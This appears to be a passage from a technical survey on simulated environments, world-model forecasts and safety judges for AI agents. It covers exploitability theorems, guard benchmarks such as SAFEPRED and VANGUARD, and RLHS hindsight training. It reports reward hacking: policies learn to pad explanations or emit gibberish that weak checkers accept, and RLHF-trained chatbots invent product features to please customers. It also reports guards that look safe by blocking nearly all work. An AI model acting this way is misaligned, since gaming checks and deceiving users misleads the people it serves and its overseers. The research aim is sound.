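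$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi)$$

In words, $\pi$ is better in reality and $\pi'$ is better in the emulator. The reward function is the same in both, so only the emulator's wrong predictions of what happens next can cause the reversal. The two routes in the storage example are such a pair of policies.

*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example of this reversal. If one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 49%, but the world model predicts 50% and 51%, its two-point error on the second action makes the worse action look better. A reversal remains possible however small the error, but a smaller error reduces the loss from choosing the worse action, which here is one percentage point.

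The theorem sets aside two uninteresting cases. A model is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value, which leaves nothing to rank. Two models are equivalent if they put the policies in the same order, even if the values differ. The remaining question is whether two models can be neither trivial nor equivalent and still have no reversal between them. Such models could disagree only about ties, where one gives two policies the same value and the other gives them different values.

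### Why a rich set of policies contains a reversal

The proof covers all non-stationary policies, which may change their behaviour during a run, and uses an argument from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). If reality and the emulator never rank two policies in opposite orders, they must share a best policy and a worst policy. An agent could then flip a weighted coin at the start of each run to choose between them. Under both models, the value of this mixture rises linearly with the chance of following the best policy.

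If another policy is worth as much as a 40% mixture in reality and a 60% mixture in the emulator, then the 50% mixture is better than that policy in reality but worse in the emulator, which is a reversal. There is no reversal only if every policy matches the same mixture under both models, and then the models are equivalent.

The coin flip does not work for stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a hallway, where a coin flipped at the start picks left or right for the whole run, but a stationary policy that mixes the two has to choose again at every step. They got around this for reward functions because a policy's value is linear in the rewards. It is not linear in the transition probabilities, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a different argument.

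At any policy, each model has a gradient, the direction of change in the action probabilities that raises the value fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, some small change raises the real value and lowers the simulated one. Taking a small step in that direction and another in the opposite direction gives two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. Such a pair always exists unless the gradients point the same way at every policy, in which case the models are equivalent. Proving this equivalence is the hard part. It relies on the value being a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement in one small region extends to all policies.

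The proof varies a policy's action probabilities in every direction, so it requires the policy set to contain an open set, meaning some policy together with all sufficiently small variations of it. On any such set, every pair of transition models that is neither trivial nor equivalent is exploitable. Restricting the set to near-optimal policies, or to policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state, doesn't prevent this, because both sets still contain open sets.

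The policies that a language model can represent may contain no open set, in which case the theorem does not formally cover them. The model's states are texts, and there are far more possible texts than weights in the network, so adjusting the weights cannot vary the action probabilities for every text independently. The local argument still applies, though. Wherever the real and simulated gradients with respect to the weights point in different directions, some small change in the weights produces a reversal, and an emulator is very unlikely to align the two gradients exactly across billions of weights.

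The proof also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the policy sees the whole state. The first assumption is mild for texts of limited length, but the second is stronger for tool-using agents. Partly observed problems can be rewritten in terms of the agent's beliefs about the state, but beliefs vary continuously, and the paper leaves continuous states to future work.

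### Choosing among a few policies

Developers often choose among a handful of saved versions of a policy, which form a finite set. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any such set and any true reward, there is a different, non-trivial reward that never reverses the ranking of any two policies in the set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this result slightly by adding a condition that rules out degenerate sets, and then shows that there is no matching guarantee for transition models.

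The counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one does so only in the first state. Whatever the transition probabilities are, the first policy earns the maximum, the second earns nothing, and the third earns an amount in between. All transition models are equivalent here, so the kind of pair that the guarantee describes doesn't exist, but none of the models is exploitable. The example shows that the guarantee can fail, and the paper doesn't determine which conditions would make a finite set safe.

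In practice, an imperfect model can rank a finite set of policies well. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, trained 45 policies on each of two simulated bodies, a running cheetah and a walker, and compared the policies' ranking in a learned world model with their ranking in the original simulation. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.962 for the cheetah and 0.800 for the walker, so about 2% and 10% of pairs were in the wrong order. Any error that two policies share cancels when they are compared, so only the difference between their errors can change their order.

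Picking the single best policy is harder than ranking pairs. On the walker, the normalized loss from choosing the policy the model ranked highest rose from 0.047 to 0.083 as the number of candidates grew from 8 to 32. On the cheetah, it stayed close to zero.

### A wrong simulator as a wrong reward

Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking in the same form, but with one environment and two reward functions. The rewards are hackable if the true reward and the proxy rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Every case of model exploitation can be converted into a case of reward hacking. Given a pair of policies whose order reverses, we can count how often each policy takes each action in each state of the real environment, then set the proxy reward for that action and state to the count for $\pi'$ minus the count for $\pi$. Policy $\pi$ still scores higher under the true reward, but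 $\pi'$ scores higher under the proxy. This proxy reproduces only that one reversal and need not resemble the emulator's error.

An error in the reward cannot always be converted into an error in the transition model. Suppose that in every state the true reward favors action 1 and the proxy favors action 2. The proxy then wrongly ranks a policy that always takes action 2 above one that always takes action 1. No transition model could cause this mistake, because neither policy's reward depends on the next state. Likewise, a safety judge can make errors that no change to the emulator would reproduce.

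### How far ahead a simulation can be trusted

Since tiny reversals are hard to avoid, the paper also defines exploitability with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if $\pi$ is better than $\pi'$ by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality, but worse by more than $\varepsilon$ in the emulator.

A limit on such reversals follows from the simulation lemma, a basic result in reinforcement learning about how far one policy's value can differ between two similar models. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found its tightest form. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ be the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count under the discount factor $\gamma$. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the models, the most they can disagree about the probability of any set of next states,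 at whichever state and action this is largest. If the two models share the same rewards, then

$$|J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi)| \;\le\; B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

The original lemma counts the same probability as an error again at every step. With $h = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, its error bound is 990, although no policy can earn more than 100. The tight bound is about 91.

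For a reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ on both sides, the errors on the two policies must add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one must exceed $\varepsilon$. That is impossible if $B \le \varepsilon$. Solving $B = \varepsilon$ for $h$ gives the largest $h$ that meets this condition, which the paper calls the safe horizon $H$:

$$H = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}}$$

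If $h \le H$, no set of policies contains a reversal larger than $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula reduces to $H = 1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$, so an error of $\delta = 0.01$ gives $H = 1 + 10 = 11$ steps, or a discount factor of about 0.91. A horizon of 101 steps would need an error of 0.0001, a hundred times smaller, although a tolerance of 1 is then also a smaller share of the total reward.

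No better guarantee is possible from $\delta$ alone. Suppose a good state gives a reward of 1 per step. One action keeps the agent there, and the other has a 1% chance of sending it to a state that gives no reward forever. At $h = 11$, always taking the safe action is worth 11 in reality and always taking the risky one is worth 10. If the emulator swaps the two actions, these values are reversed in the emulator.

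Few models produce reversals as large as the theorem allows. In three-state examples with a discount factor of 0.9, one pair of models with $\delta = 0.81$ had a largest reversal of 0.66, while another with $\delta = 0.64$ had one of 4.35. The less accurate emulator thus had the smaller reversal, although the theorem's limits for the two pairs were nearly the same, at 8.79 and 8.52. Zhu and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the world model always gets an irrelevant detail wrong, so its $\delta$ is 1, yet it values every policy exactly. An emulator that gets every timestamp wrong could be like this, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ the theorem would justify relying on it for only two steps.

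Because $\delta$ is a maximum, one bad prediction can undo the guarantee. In the storage example, a 27-percentage-point underestimate of the chance that deleting a volume causes harm cuts the safe horizon at $\varepsilon = 1$ to about 2.9 steps.

### From rewards to safety costs

To apply the definition to safety, define the reward as the negative of the cost. A reversal then means that $\pi'$ is more harmful than $\pi$ in reality but less harmful in simulation. The cost function must be the same in both, which is possible with a simulation-informed judge if the next state includes the outcome and the agent incurs the cost there. With costs between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is unchanged because it depends only on the width of the reward range. If the score is reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, that width is $1+\lambda$, and the guaranteed tolerance grows by the same factor.

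These figures allow for a cost at every step. If an accident can happen only once in a run and costs 1, the same reasoning with $h = 11$ and $\delta = 0.01$ rules out a reversal only when the real difference in accident rates is larger than 1/11. This emulator, with an error of at most 1% per step, could therefore make the more accident-prone policy look safer even when its real accident rate is nine percentage points higher.

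All of this assumes a judge that assigns the true cost to whatever state it sees. Lobel and Parr's full bound has room for one that errs. If the judge is off by at most $\varepsilon_R$ per step, the bound becomes

$$h - \frac{(1-\varepsilon_R)\,h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

With $\varepsilon_R = 0.05$, the bound in the 11-step example rises from 1 to 1.5, and the horizon must shrink to about 8.6 steps to bring it back to 1. But $\varepsilon_R$ is also a maximum, so a judge that gives a cost of 0 to a single disastrous state has an error of 1. The bound then equals $h$, which guarantees nothing.

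A limit on cost raises a different problem, because whether a policy meets the limit depends on the size of its cost, not its rank. Suppose three policies have true costs of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, and the emulator halves them all. The emulator still ranks the policies correctly and the models are equivalent, so there is nothing to exploit in the paper's sense. But with a limit of 0.05, the second policy passes at a simulated cost of 0.04, even though its true cost of 0.08 is over the limit.

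As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, treat this constrained case for robots. They prove that

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; C_{\text{sim}}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim},\pi}[D]$$

where $D$ is the distance between the simulated and real next states, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. $L$ is how sharply the expected future cost can change between neighbouring states. Adding a large enough penalty for $D$ to the cost during training restores the guarantee, so that a policy within the limit in simulation is also within it in reality. Since $D$ is unknown without real data, As and colleagues use the disagreement between simulators with different physical settings instead, and this kept two physical robots within their limits on first use.

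The method suits robots better than databases. Moving a robot's leg by a millimetre rarely changes what happens afterwards by much, so $L$ is moderate. In a cloud account, a single setting that places the backups in the same volume as the data can make an otherwise harmless deletion disastrous, so $L$ could be enormous.

### Whether training finds the reversal

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. The same applies to exploitable models. If the real and simulated gradients were one degree apart, the model would still reverse the ranking of some pairs of policies, but following the simulated gradient would achieve more than 99.9% of the fastest possible real improvement. According to Zhu and colleagues, a small enough step along the simulated gradient improves the real value whenever the gradient's error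 is smaller than the simulated gradient. This condition may well hold early in training. But as the policy nears a peak of the simulated score, the simulated gradient shrinks towards zero while the model's error need not, so the protection is weakest for the policies that training finally selects.

Even in that case, Lobel and Parr show that the policy that is best in the simulator loses at most twice the simulation-lemma bound compared with the policy that is best in reality. In the running example, the most it can lose is 2 out of a possible 11.

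To test the effect of further training, Ariq and Ahmad gave ten policies per task another 500 gradient steps against the frozen world model. Real returns fell by an average of 22 on the cheetah and 29 on the walker, but predicted returns also fell, by about 5 and 17, so on average the policies were not gaining simulated performance at the expense of real performance. Individual cases did fit the definition. For example, one cheetah policy's predicted return rose from 371.6 to 372.9 while its real return dropped from 328.8 to 150.0.

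A definition closer to what developers need would compare the policy before and after training. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes such a definition for reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and optimising the proxy must leave the true reward lower than the base policy's. If the same definition were applied to simulated costs, an agent would count as exploiting the emulator only if its real cost were higher after safety training than before, so a widening cost gap alone would not be enough.

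Wrong predictions can mislead language agents even without any training. In tool-use tests of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, Zhu and colleagues found that always following a world model lowered average task success from 63% to 51%. Following it only when the predicted advantage exceeded the world model's estimated error raised success to 92%. These tests measured task completion, not harm.

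## How reliable safety judgements are when they rest on predicted outcomes

Simulation-informed judges depend on predictions that may be wrong, and three works from 2026 measure how well such judges perform. Two present guards, safety judges that check an agent's actions while it works and can stop them. The third tests which steps of such guards fail. None of the three involved training an agent on the guard's verdicts, so their results describe judges that no policy has adapted to.

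### Predicting damage before a click

Chen and colleagues designed SAFEPRED for agents that operate a computer through its screens and menus. In their motivating example, an agent gets one project running by changing the computer's main Python installation, but this breaks the package manager and other services that depend on the old version. A guard that considers only the current screen and the proposed action would probably allow the change.

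SAFEPRED uses a language model to extract rules from safety documents, merge duplicates and add a general rule that every action must serve the user's task. Each time the agent proposes an action, a language model receives the rules, the screen's contents as text, the task, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps. It predicts what will change on the screen, then describes the longer-term effect, such as whether the action advances the task, creates an obstacle or does something irreversible. It doesn't simulate the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider long chains of simulated screens unreliable.

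The same response lists the rules that the action would break, and the guard converts them into a risk score. If the score is at or below a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action. Because one response contains both the prediction and the verdict, emulator errors are hard to tell from judge errors.

Chen and colleagues tested SAFEPRED on OS-Harm and WASP, using an agent based on GPT-4o. OS-Harm consists of desktop tasks in which the agent may follow planted instructions or cause harm by its own mistakes. In WASP, the instructions are planted on GitHub and Reddit pages. The comparison system, HarmonyGuard, checks actions against written rules without predicting their consequences.

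| Guard | OS-Harm: rules followed | OS-Harm: tasks completed | WASP: rules followed | WASP: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SAFEPRED | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The evidence is much weaker for delayed harm, which is the reason for predicting consequences. Only 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks involved delayed risks, and the agent followed the rules in 41 of those without any guard. SAFEPRED raised this to 44. A generic safety prompt did too, but with that prompt the agent completed only one of the tasks. Removing the long-term prediction from SAFEPRED brought the number back to 41, but a difference of three tasks is too small to show much.

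In another test, SAFEPRED labelled individual steps from recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. It was right 90.6% of the time and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe steps. Chen and colleagues don't give its recall, the share of unsafe steps that it caught, and recall depends heavily on how common unsafe steps were. If a fraction $p$ of the steps was unsafe, the two published figures imply

$$\text{recall} = 0.955 - \frac{0.049}{p}$$

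Recall would be about 86% if half the steps were unsafe, 71% if a fifth were, and 47% if a tenth were. A judge with the same accuracy could therefore catch most unsafe steps or miss more than half of them.

### Training a guard on simulated futures

SAFEPRED mainly prompts existing language models. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead trained a guard to predict what an agent will do and to judge it. They generated the agent runs used for training without executing real tools. Several language models created a task, a set of tools and, in some cases, an attack hidden in a tool's output. Another model acted as the agent, and a simulator produced the result of each tool call. A reviewer model discarded runs that were incomplete or didn't contain the intended risk.

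GPT-5.5 then split each run at important decisions. It labelled the part before the split safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe, and summarized what happened afterwards. This produced 75,180 examples. The "true" future in each example is simulated, so a guard trained on them may inherit the simulator's blind spots.

The resulting guard, VANGUARD, is an 8-billion-parameter model. It first writes a short factual forecast of the agent's next actions and their results, with no judgement of whether they are harmful. It then reads the run so far together with the forecast and assigns one of the three labels. The instructions for this second step include a warning that the forecast may be wrong.

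Training links the two tasks through their rewards. For each partial run, the model writes eight forecasts, and for each forecast it makes eight judgements. A judgement earns up to 0.9 for the correct label and 0.1 for the correct format. The usefulness $u_k$ of forecast $k$ is the average reward of the eight judgements based on it. The forecast itself then earns

$$r_k = (1-w)\,\text{Sim}(S_k, s) + w\,u_k$$

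Here $S_k$ is the forecast, $s$ is the summary of what happened, and $\text{Sim}$ measures how well they agree. The weight $w$ balances fidelity against usefulness and is 0.5 in VANGUARD.

The weights given to similarity and usefulness can change which forecast scores higher. Suppose an accurate forecast has a similarity of 0.8, but only half of the judgements based on it are correct, so its usefulness is 0.55. A second forecast describes a dramatic accident that never happens and has a similarity of 0.3, but it leads to the correct label every time, so its usefulness is 1. With equal weights, the accurate forecast scores higher, at 0.675 against 0.65. If only usefulness counts, the second forecast scores higher, at 1 against 0.55.

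Xiong and colleagues tested the guard on an agent based on Qwen3-32B, which they did not train. Across four benchmarks, attacks or other unsafe behaviour succeeded in an average of 7.1% of cases with the guard, 23.0% with six other defences and 39.7% without a guard. They compared variants of the guard on three of these benchmarks. The last column gives the completion rate on 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a test of tool-using agents.

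| Guard | Average harm rate | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 68.0% |
| Forecasts rewarded for fidelity only | 14.5% | 35.1% |
| Forecasts rewarded for usefulness only | 12.9% | 39.2% |
| Forecasts rewarded for both (VANGUARD) | 7.2% | 68.0% |
| Forecasting and judging trained separately | 25.4% | 63.9% |
| VANGUARD without a forecast at run time | 12.3% | 55.7% |
| VANGUARD given the true future | 5.2% | 68.0% |

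Forecasts clearly helped this guard, and rewarding only one of the two goals made it less safe and much more obstructive. Xiong and colleagues trained each variant only once, which makes small differences unreliable, but these differences are large.

Showing the judge the true future instead of a predicted one reduced the harm rate by only 2 points, so perfect forecasts would remove little more than a quarter of this judge's remaining failures. The rest must come from errors in judging actions or blocking them. One possible reason is that the guard blocks only actions it labels unsafe and lets those it labels potentially unsafe proceed.

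Xiong and colleagues call the true-future result an upper bound, but a more cautious guard can achieve a lower harm rate. With $w = 0.75$, the harm rate fell to 3.4%, while the completion rate on harmless tasks dropped to 46.4%. The guard apparently became safer by blocking more rather than by forecasting better.

It also did worse when it had less of the run to work from. The average harm rate was 28.0% with only the first quarter of each run, 17.5% with the first half and 7.2% with the whole run. Foresight seems to help less when there is a longer gap between the available evidence and the harm.

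### Three ways to use a forecast

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how much an agent gains from forecasts, and why, in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They used GPT-5.6-Terra, Qwen3.5-27B and the Flash versions of Gemini 3.7 and GLM-5.3 as agents. By default, the model acting as the agent also made the predictions. They tested the agents on HarnessAudit, which covers office work under limits on tools, resources and the flow of information, and IS-Bench, which covers simulated household tasks.

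Each agent was tested under three conditions. In the first, it had no outside forecasts. In the second, it could request a forecast and ignore it. In the third, a gate checked its actions and blocked any with a high predicted risk, and the agent then revised the blocked action for the gate to check again. In each cell of the table, the first number measures safety and the second measures completion. For HarnessAudit, both are scores out of 100. For IS-Bench, the first is the percentage of runs that succeeded with confirmed safety, and the second is the percentage that succeeded with or without it.

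| Environment and agent | No forecast | Optional forecast | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessAudit, Qwen | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| HarnessAudit, Gemini | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| HarnessAudit, GLM | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| HarnessAudit, GPT | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |
| IS-Bench, Qwen | 23.0 / 77.6 | 24.2 / 77.6 | 22.4 / 77.6 |
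| IS-Bench, Gemini | 20.4 / 96.2 | 20.0 / 96.8 | 33.0 / 92.6 |
| IS-Bench, GLM | 28.3 / 98.7 | 28.9 / 96.6 | 21.2 / 94.2 |
| IS-Bench, GPT | 27.5 / 97.5 | 22.0 / 95.0 | 26.0 / 94.0 |

The gate raised the safety score of every agent in HarnessAudit. In the household tasks of IS-Bench, it helped only Gemini, and GLM's rate of safe success fell by 7 points. Agents with the gate used about six times as many tokens as agents working without forecasts in HarnessAudit, and three times as many in IS-Bench.

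Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. Zhao and colleagues ran Qwen without forecasts in HarnessAudit three times, once as the baseline for each of three predictors, and its safety score ranged from 76.8 to 78.8. GPT's rate of safe success in the household tasks fell by 5.5 points when forecasts were optional, even though it never requested one there. That drop must come from chance or from an effect of just offering the tool.

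Optional forecasts seemed to make Qwen less safe in HarnessAudit. Its safety score fell by 3.4 points when it made its own predictions, 5.9 points when Gemini made them and 4.8 points when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. The agents usually changed their next action after a forecast, but few of these changes turned an unsafe action into a safe one.

Another possible cause is that agents use simulators poorly, even when the forecasts are accurate. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents an exact copy of their environment in which to try out actions in navigation, robot and puzzle tasks. Most of the models did worse on average with the copy than without it. Qian and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor decisions about when to simulate and how to interpret the results.

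### Risks hidden by good accuracy

Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts separately from the agents' decisions. They gave seven models the beginnings of recorded runs, each with a proposed action and some or all of the safety rules, and asked them to predict whether that action, or a particular later one, would be risky. The later actions were up to five steps ahead in HarnessAudit and up to two in IS-Bench.

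For several models, recall dropped markedly beyond the proposed action while accuracy stayed fairly stable. This is possible because most actions are harmless. If 50 of 1,000 actions are risky, a predictor that catches 45 of them and raises 50 false alarms has 94.5% accuracy and 90% recall. A predictor that catches only 10 and raises 5 false alarms has 95.5% accuracy but 20% recall.

Zhao and colleagues found something similar with Qwen3.5-27B in HarnessAudit. They compared asking the model directly about a later action with having it predict the run step by step, which is closer to what an emulator does. At the longest horizon, with all the rules available, the step-by-step method had higher accuracy but lower recall, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have picked the method that missed more risks.

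Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, however, kept its recall comparatively stable when asked directly, and some models' recall recovered at later steps in the household tasks. The test is also harder than an emulator's job in one respect, because the predictor has to guess the agent's later actions as well as their effects, while in simulated training the policy supplies the actions. The fall in recall therefore can't be attributed entirely to errors about how the environment works.

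### Safer scores from wrong predictions

If a gate improves safety because its forecasts are right, corrupting the forecasts should undo the improvement. Zhao and colleagues tried this in HarnessAudit. In one version, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text but kept the yes-or-no risk verdict. In another, they reversed the whole forecast, so the gate blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be risky. They also replaced the prediction with the result of executing the action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment. The figures are for Qwen.

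| Forecast supplied to the gate and agent | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| None (no gate) | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated explanation, original verdict | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Fully reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result from the sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Reversing the forecasts gave the highest safety score in the table but almost stopped the agent from working. Most proposed actions are harmless, so a reversed gate blocks most of them, and an agent that does little has few chances to break a rule. With reversed forecasts, Gemini's safety score was 100.0 and its completion score was 4.7. A guard can therefore score well on safety by blocking most actions, and this problem is visible only in the completion score.

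The result with unrelated text is harder to interpret because the original verdict still reached the gate and may have been the useful part of the prediction. Zhao and colleagues take the result as evidence that safety gains don't require an informative explanation. That is true for Qwen, but for Gemini the unrelated text lowered both safety and completion.

The sandbox removes prediction error for the action being checked. It did not make Qwen or GLM safer than ordinary forecasts did, but Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4. Even a correct outcome covers only one action and only the harms that the available checks detect. Many of VANGUARD's failures also remained when it used the true future instead of a forecast.

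### A zero-risk forecast as reassurance

Zhao and colleagues also examined the agents' recorded reasoning. In one run, an agent preparing to publish a document requested a forecast and received a risk score of 0. It wrote that this "supports proceeding with the publish" and published without another check. Skipping another check did no recorded harm, because earlier checks had already supported publication.

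In a similar case with a worse outcome, an agent was about to submit a compliance report and requested a forecast because the filing was irreversible. The predictor found no violations, and the agent submitted the report unchanged. The benchmark's evaluator then recorded a breach of an access rule. The agent was right to check at that point, but the forecast missed the risk. Such traces can't show how often this happens, though they fit Qwen's lower safety scores when forecasts were optional.

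The gate failed in another way when an agent tried to pour water beside a live power strip. The gate first blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, which was impossible in that environment. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor's output still mentioned the live strip but put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The gate allowed the action, and the run failed both the safety check and the task check.

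The hazard was the same in both proposals. If the gate's verdict were used as a penalty in training, the second attempt would count as acceptable. A policy that encountered this error often enough could learn to attempt a useless precaution and then repeat the blocked action.

### Missed risks as a training signal

False alarms discourage harmless actions, and developers can usually see this in the completion rate. A missed risk is harder to notice because it lowers the measured harm, and training may then reinforce the harmful action if it earns more reward.

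Misses that occur at random are the easier case. Suppose a judge misses a fraction $m$ of harmful runs and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of harmless ones, whatever the policy does. With costs of 0 and 1, the measured cost is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{c}] = f + (1-m-f)\,\mathbb{E}[c]$$

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect checkers, mostly for mathematics and code, uses the same relation for rewards. With a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the true cost is multiplied by 0.55. This shrinks the differences in cost between policies but keeps the policies in the same order, and a penalty weight about 1.8 times as large restores the original balance with reward.

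This correction fails when misses depend on what the policy does. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong approvals that a policy can learn to trigger can stop its progress or make training collapse. In one arithmetic experiment they describe, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". After training with this checker, 0.6% of answers were correct, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct one. When a wrong approval occurred only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

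Recall on risky cases is therefore a better basis for choosing a judge than accuracy, but average recall can hide a kind of harm that the judge always misses. Suppose one judge misses a random 40% of every kind of harm, and another catches everything except deleted backups, which make up 5% of the harm before training. The second judge has the higher recall, 95% against 60%, but an agent trained with it gets no penalty for deleting backups, whatever the penalty weight. If deleting backups also earns more reward, training will favour it.

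Experiments with text checkers support this concern. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) had a checker accept the same wrong answer to more or fewer questions while holding the overall rate of wrong approvals fixed. The policy exploited the wrong answer more when the checker accepted it for more questions. Two repairs that removed the same number of checker errors led to policies whose true accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points.

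In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to explain the decisions of rules that determine whether an agent's tool call may proceed. They calculated exactly which of the model's stated reasons were relevant. One flawed checker didn't penalize irrelevant reasons, and the model learned to pad its explanations. Its score from this checker reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

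In the same experiments, a language-model judge caused no such damage because, despite its errors, it still mostly ranked good explanations above bad ones. Arunkumar and colleagues could predict this kind of difference before training by measuring how often a checker preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it erred by scoring too leniently or too strictly. A developer could run a similar test on a safety judge with pairs of harmful and harmless actions, paying most attention to harmful actions that it scores too leniently.

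Testing a judge before training may still overstate how reliable it will be during training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a small model that checked mathematical answers accurately on a fixed set. After about 450 training steps, its rewards diverged from those of a stronger judge because the policy had learned to produce single symbols and gibberish that the small model accepted. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more gradual decline in a weak judge of medical answers. Its rate of wrongly given credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training, for policies of three sizes.

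These experiments trained policies to write answers or explanations, not to use tools. No agent has been trained in a comparable way against SAFEPRED, VANGUARD or the gates that Zhao and colleagues tested. At run time, an agent can revise a blocked action, but it doesn't update its policy on thousands of verdicts. The recall of these systems could fall if an agent were trained on their verdicts.

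A developer choosing a judge for training should compare recall at a tolerable rate of false alarms, because a judge that flags every action catches every risk, but training against it would teach the agent to do nothing. The developer should compare judges separately for each kind of harm and each horizon, and repeat the comparison on the policy's current actions as training proceeds. The test set also has to include actions that the judge approved, with their outcomes checked in a sandbox, because any risks the judge missed are among them.

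## Training on feedback given after a simulated outcome

None of those guards had been tested against an agent trained on its verdicts. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on judgements made after a simulated outcome, then tested them with real people. The chatbots became much more honest. This is the best evidence that simulated outcomes can work as a training signal, although the chatbots gave shopping advice and had no tools or safety rules.

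### Approval before the product arrives

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare conversations. The ratings usually come at the end of the conversation, before the person has acted on the advice. For example, a shopper told that a television has 8K resolution is pleased whether or not the claim is true, and finds out only when the television arrives.

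Training on such ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for raising expectations. Liang and colleagues call the result "positive illusion", in which the chatbot invents or exaggerates good features and plays down bad ones. More careful evaluators might not solve this, because they would still have to predict how the purchase turns out, mostly from what the chatbot tells them. In hindsight simulation, evaluators see the simulated outcome before they give their judgement.

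### A simulated purchase, step by step

The chatbots were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. Each customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. The chatbot's instructions listed the products' features, but the customer had to ask about them.

After the conversation, the customer model reasoned about its options and chose to buy one of the three products or nothing. It then learned whether its purchase met the requirement. The customer also visited a second store with its own chatbot, then picked the store with the more satisfactory service. Under immediate feedback, the customer made this comparison without learning the outcome.

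With partial hindsight, the customer learns only part of the outcome, as a real buyer would, and nothing about the products it did not buy. With oracle hindsight, it receives all the outcome information.

Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each chatbot model and trained on 10,000 of them, using two main methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the chatbot directly towards the preferred conversation in each recorded pair. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) first trains a reward model to predict the preferences. The chatbot then generates new answers and learns from the reward model's scores.

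### Satisfaction and true utility

True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. It is 1 for a suitable purchase, unless the customer also cares about price, in which case it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B on 1,200 test scenarios, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1.

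| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Training on immediate feedback produced highly satisfied customers, but many of them bought the wrong products. A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed. Satisfaction rose during training as true utility fell, so a developer who watched only the ratings would have thought the chatbot was steadily improving. PPO was more harmful than DPO, perhaps because it let the chatbot try new answers and keep the ones customers liked.

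Hindsight made the average utility positive with both methods. The best possible average is below 1, because some stores stock nothing suitable and the right advice there is to buy nothing.

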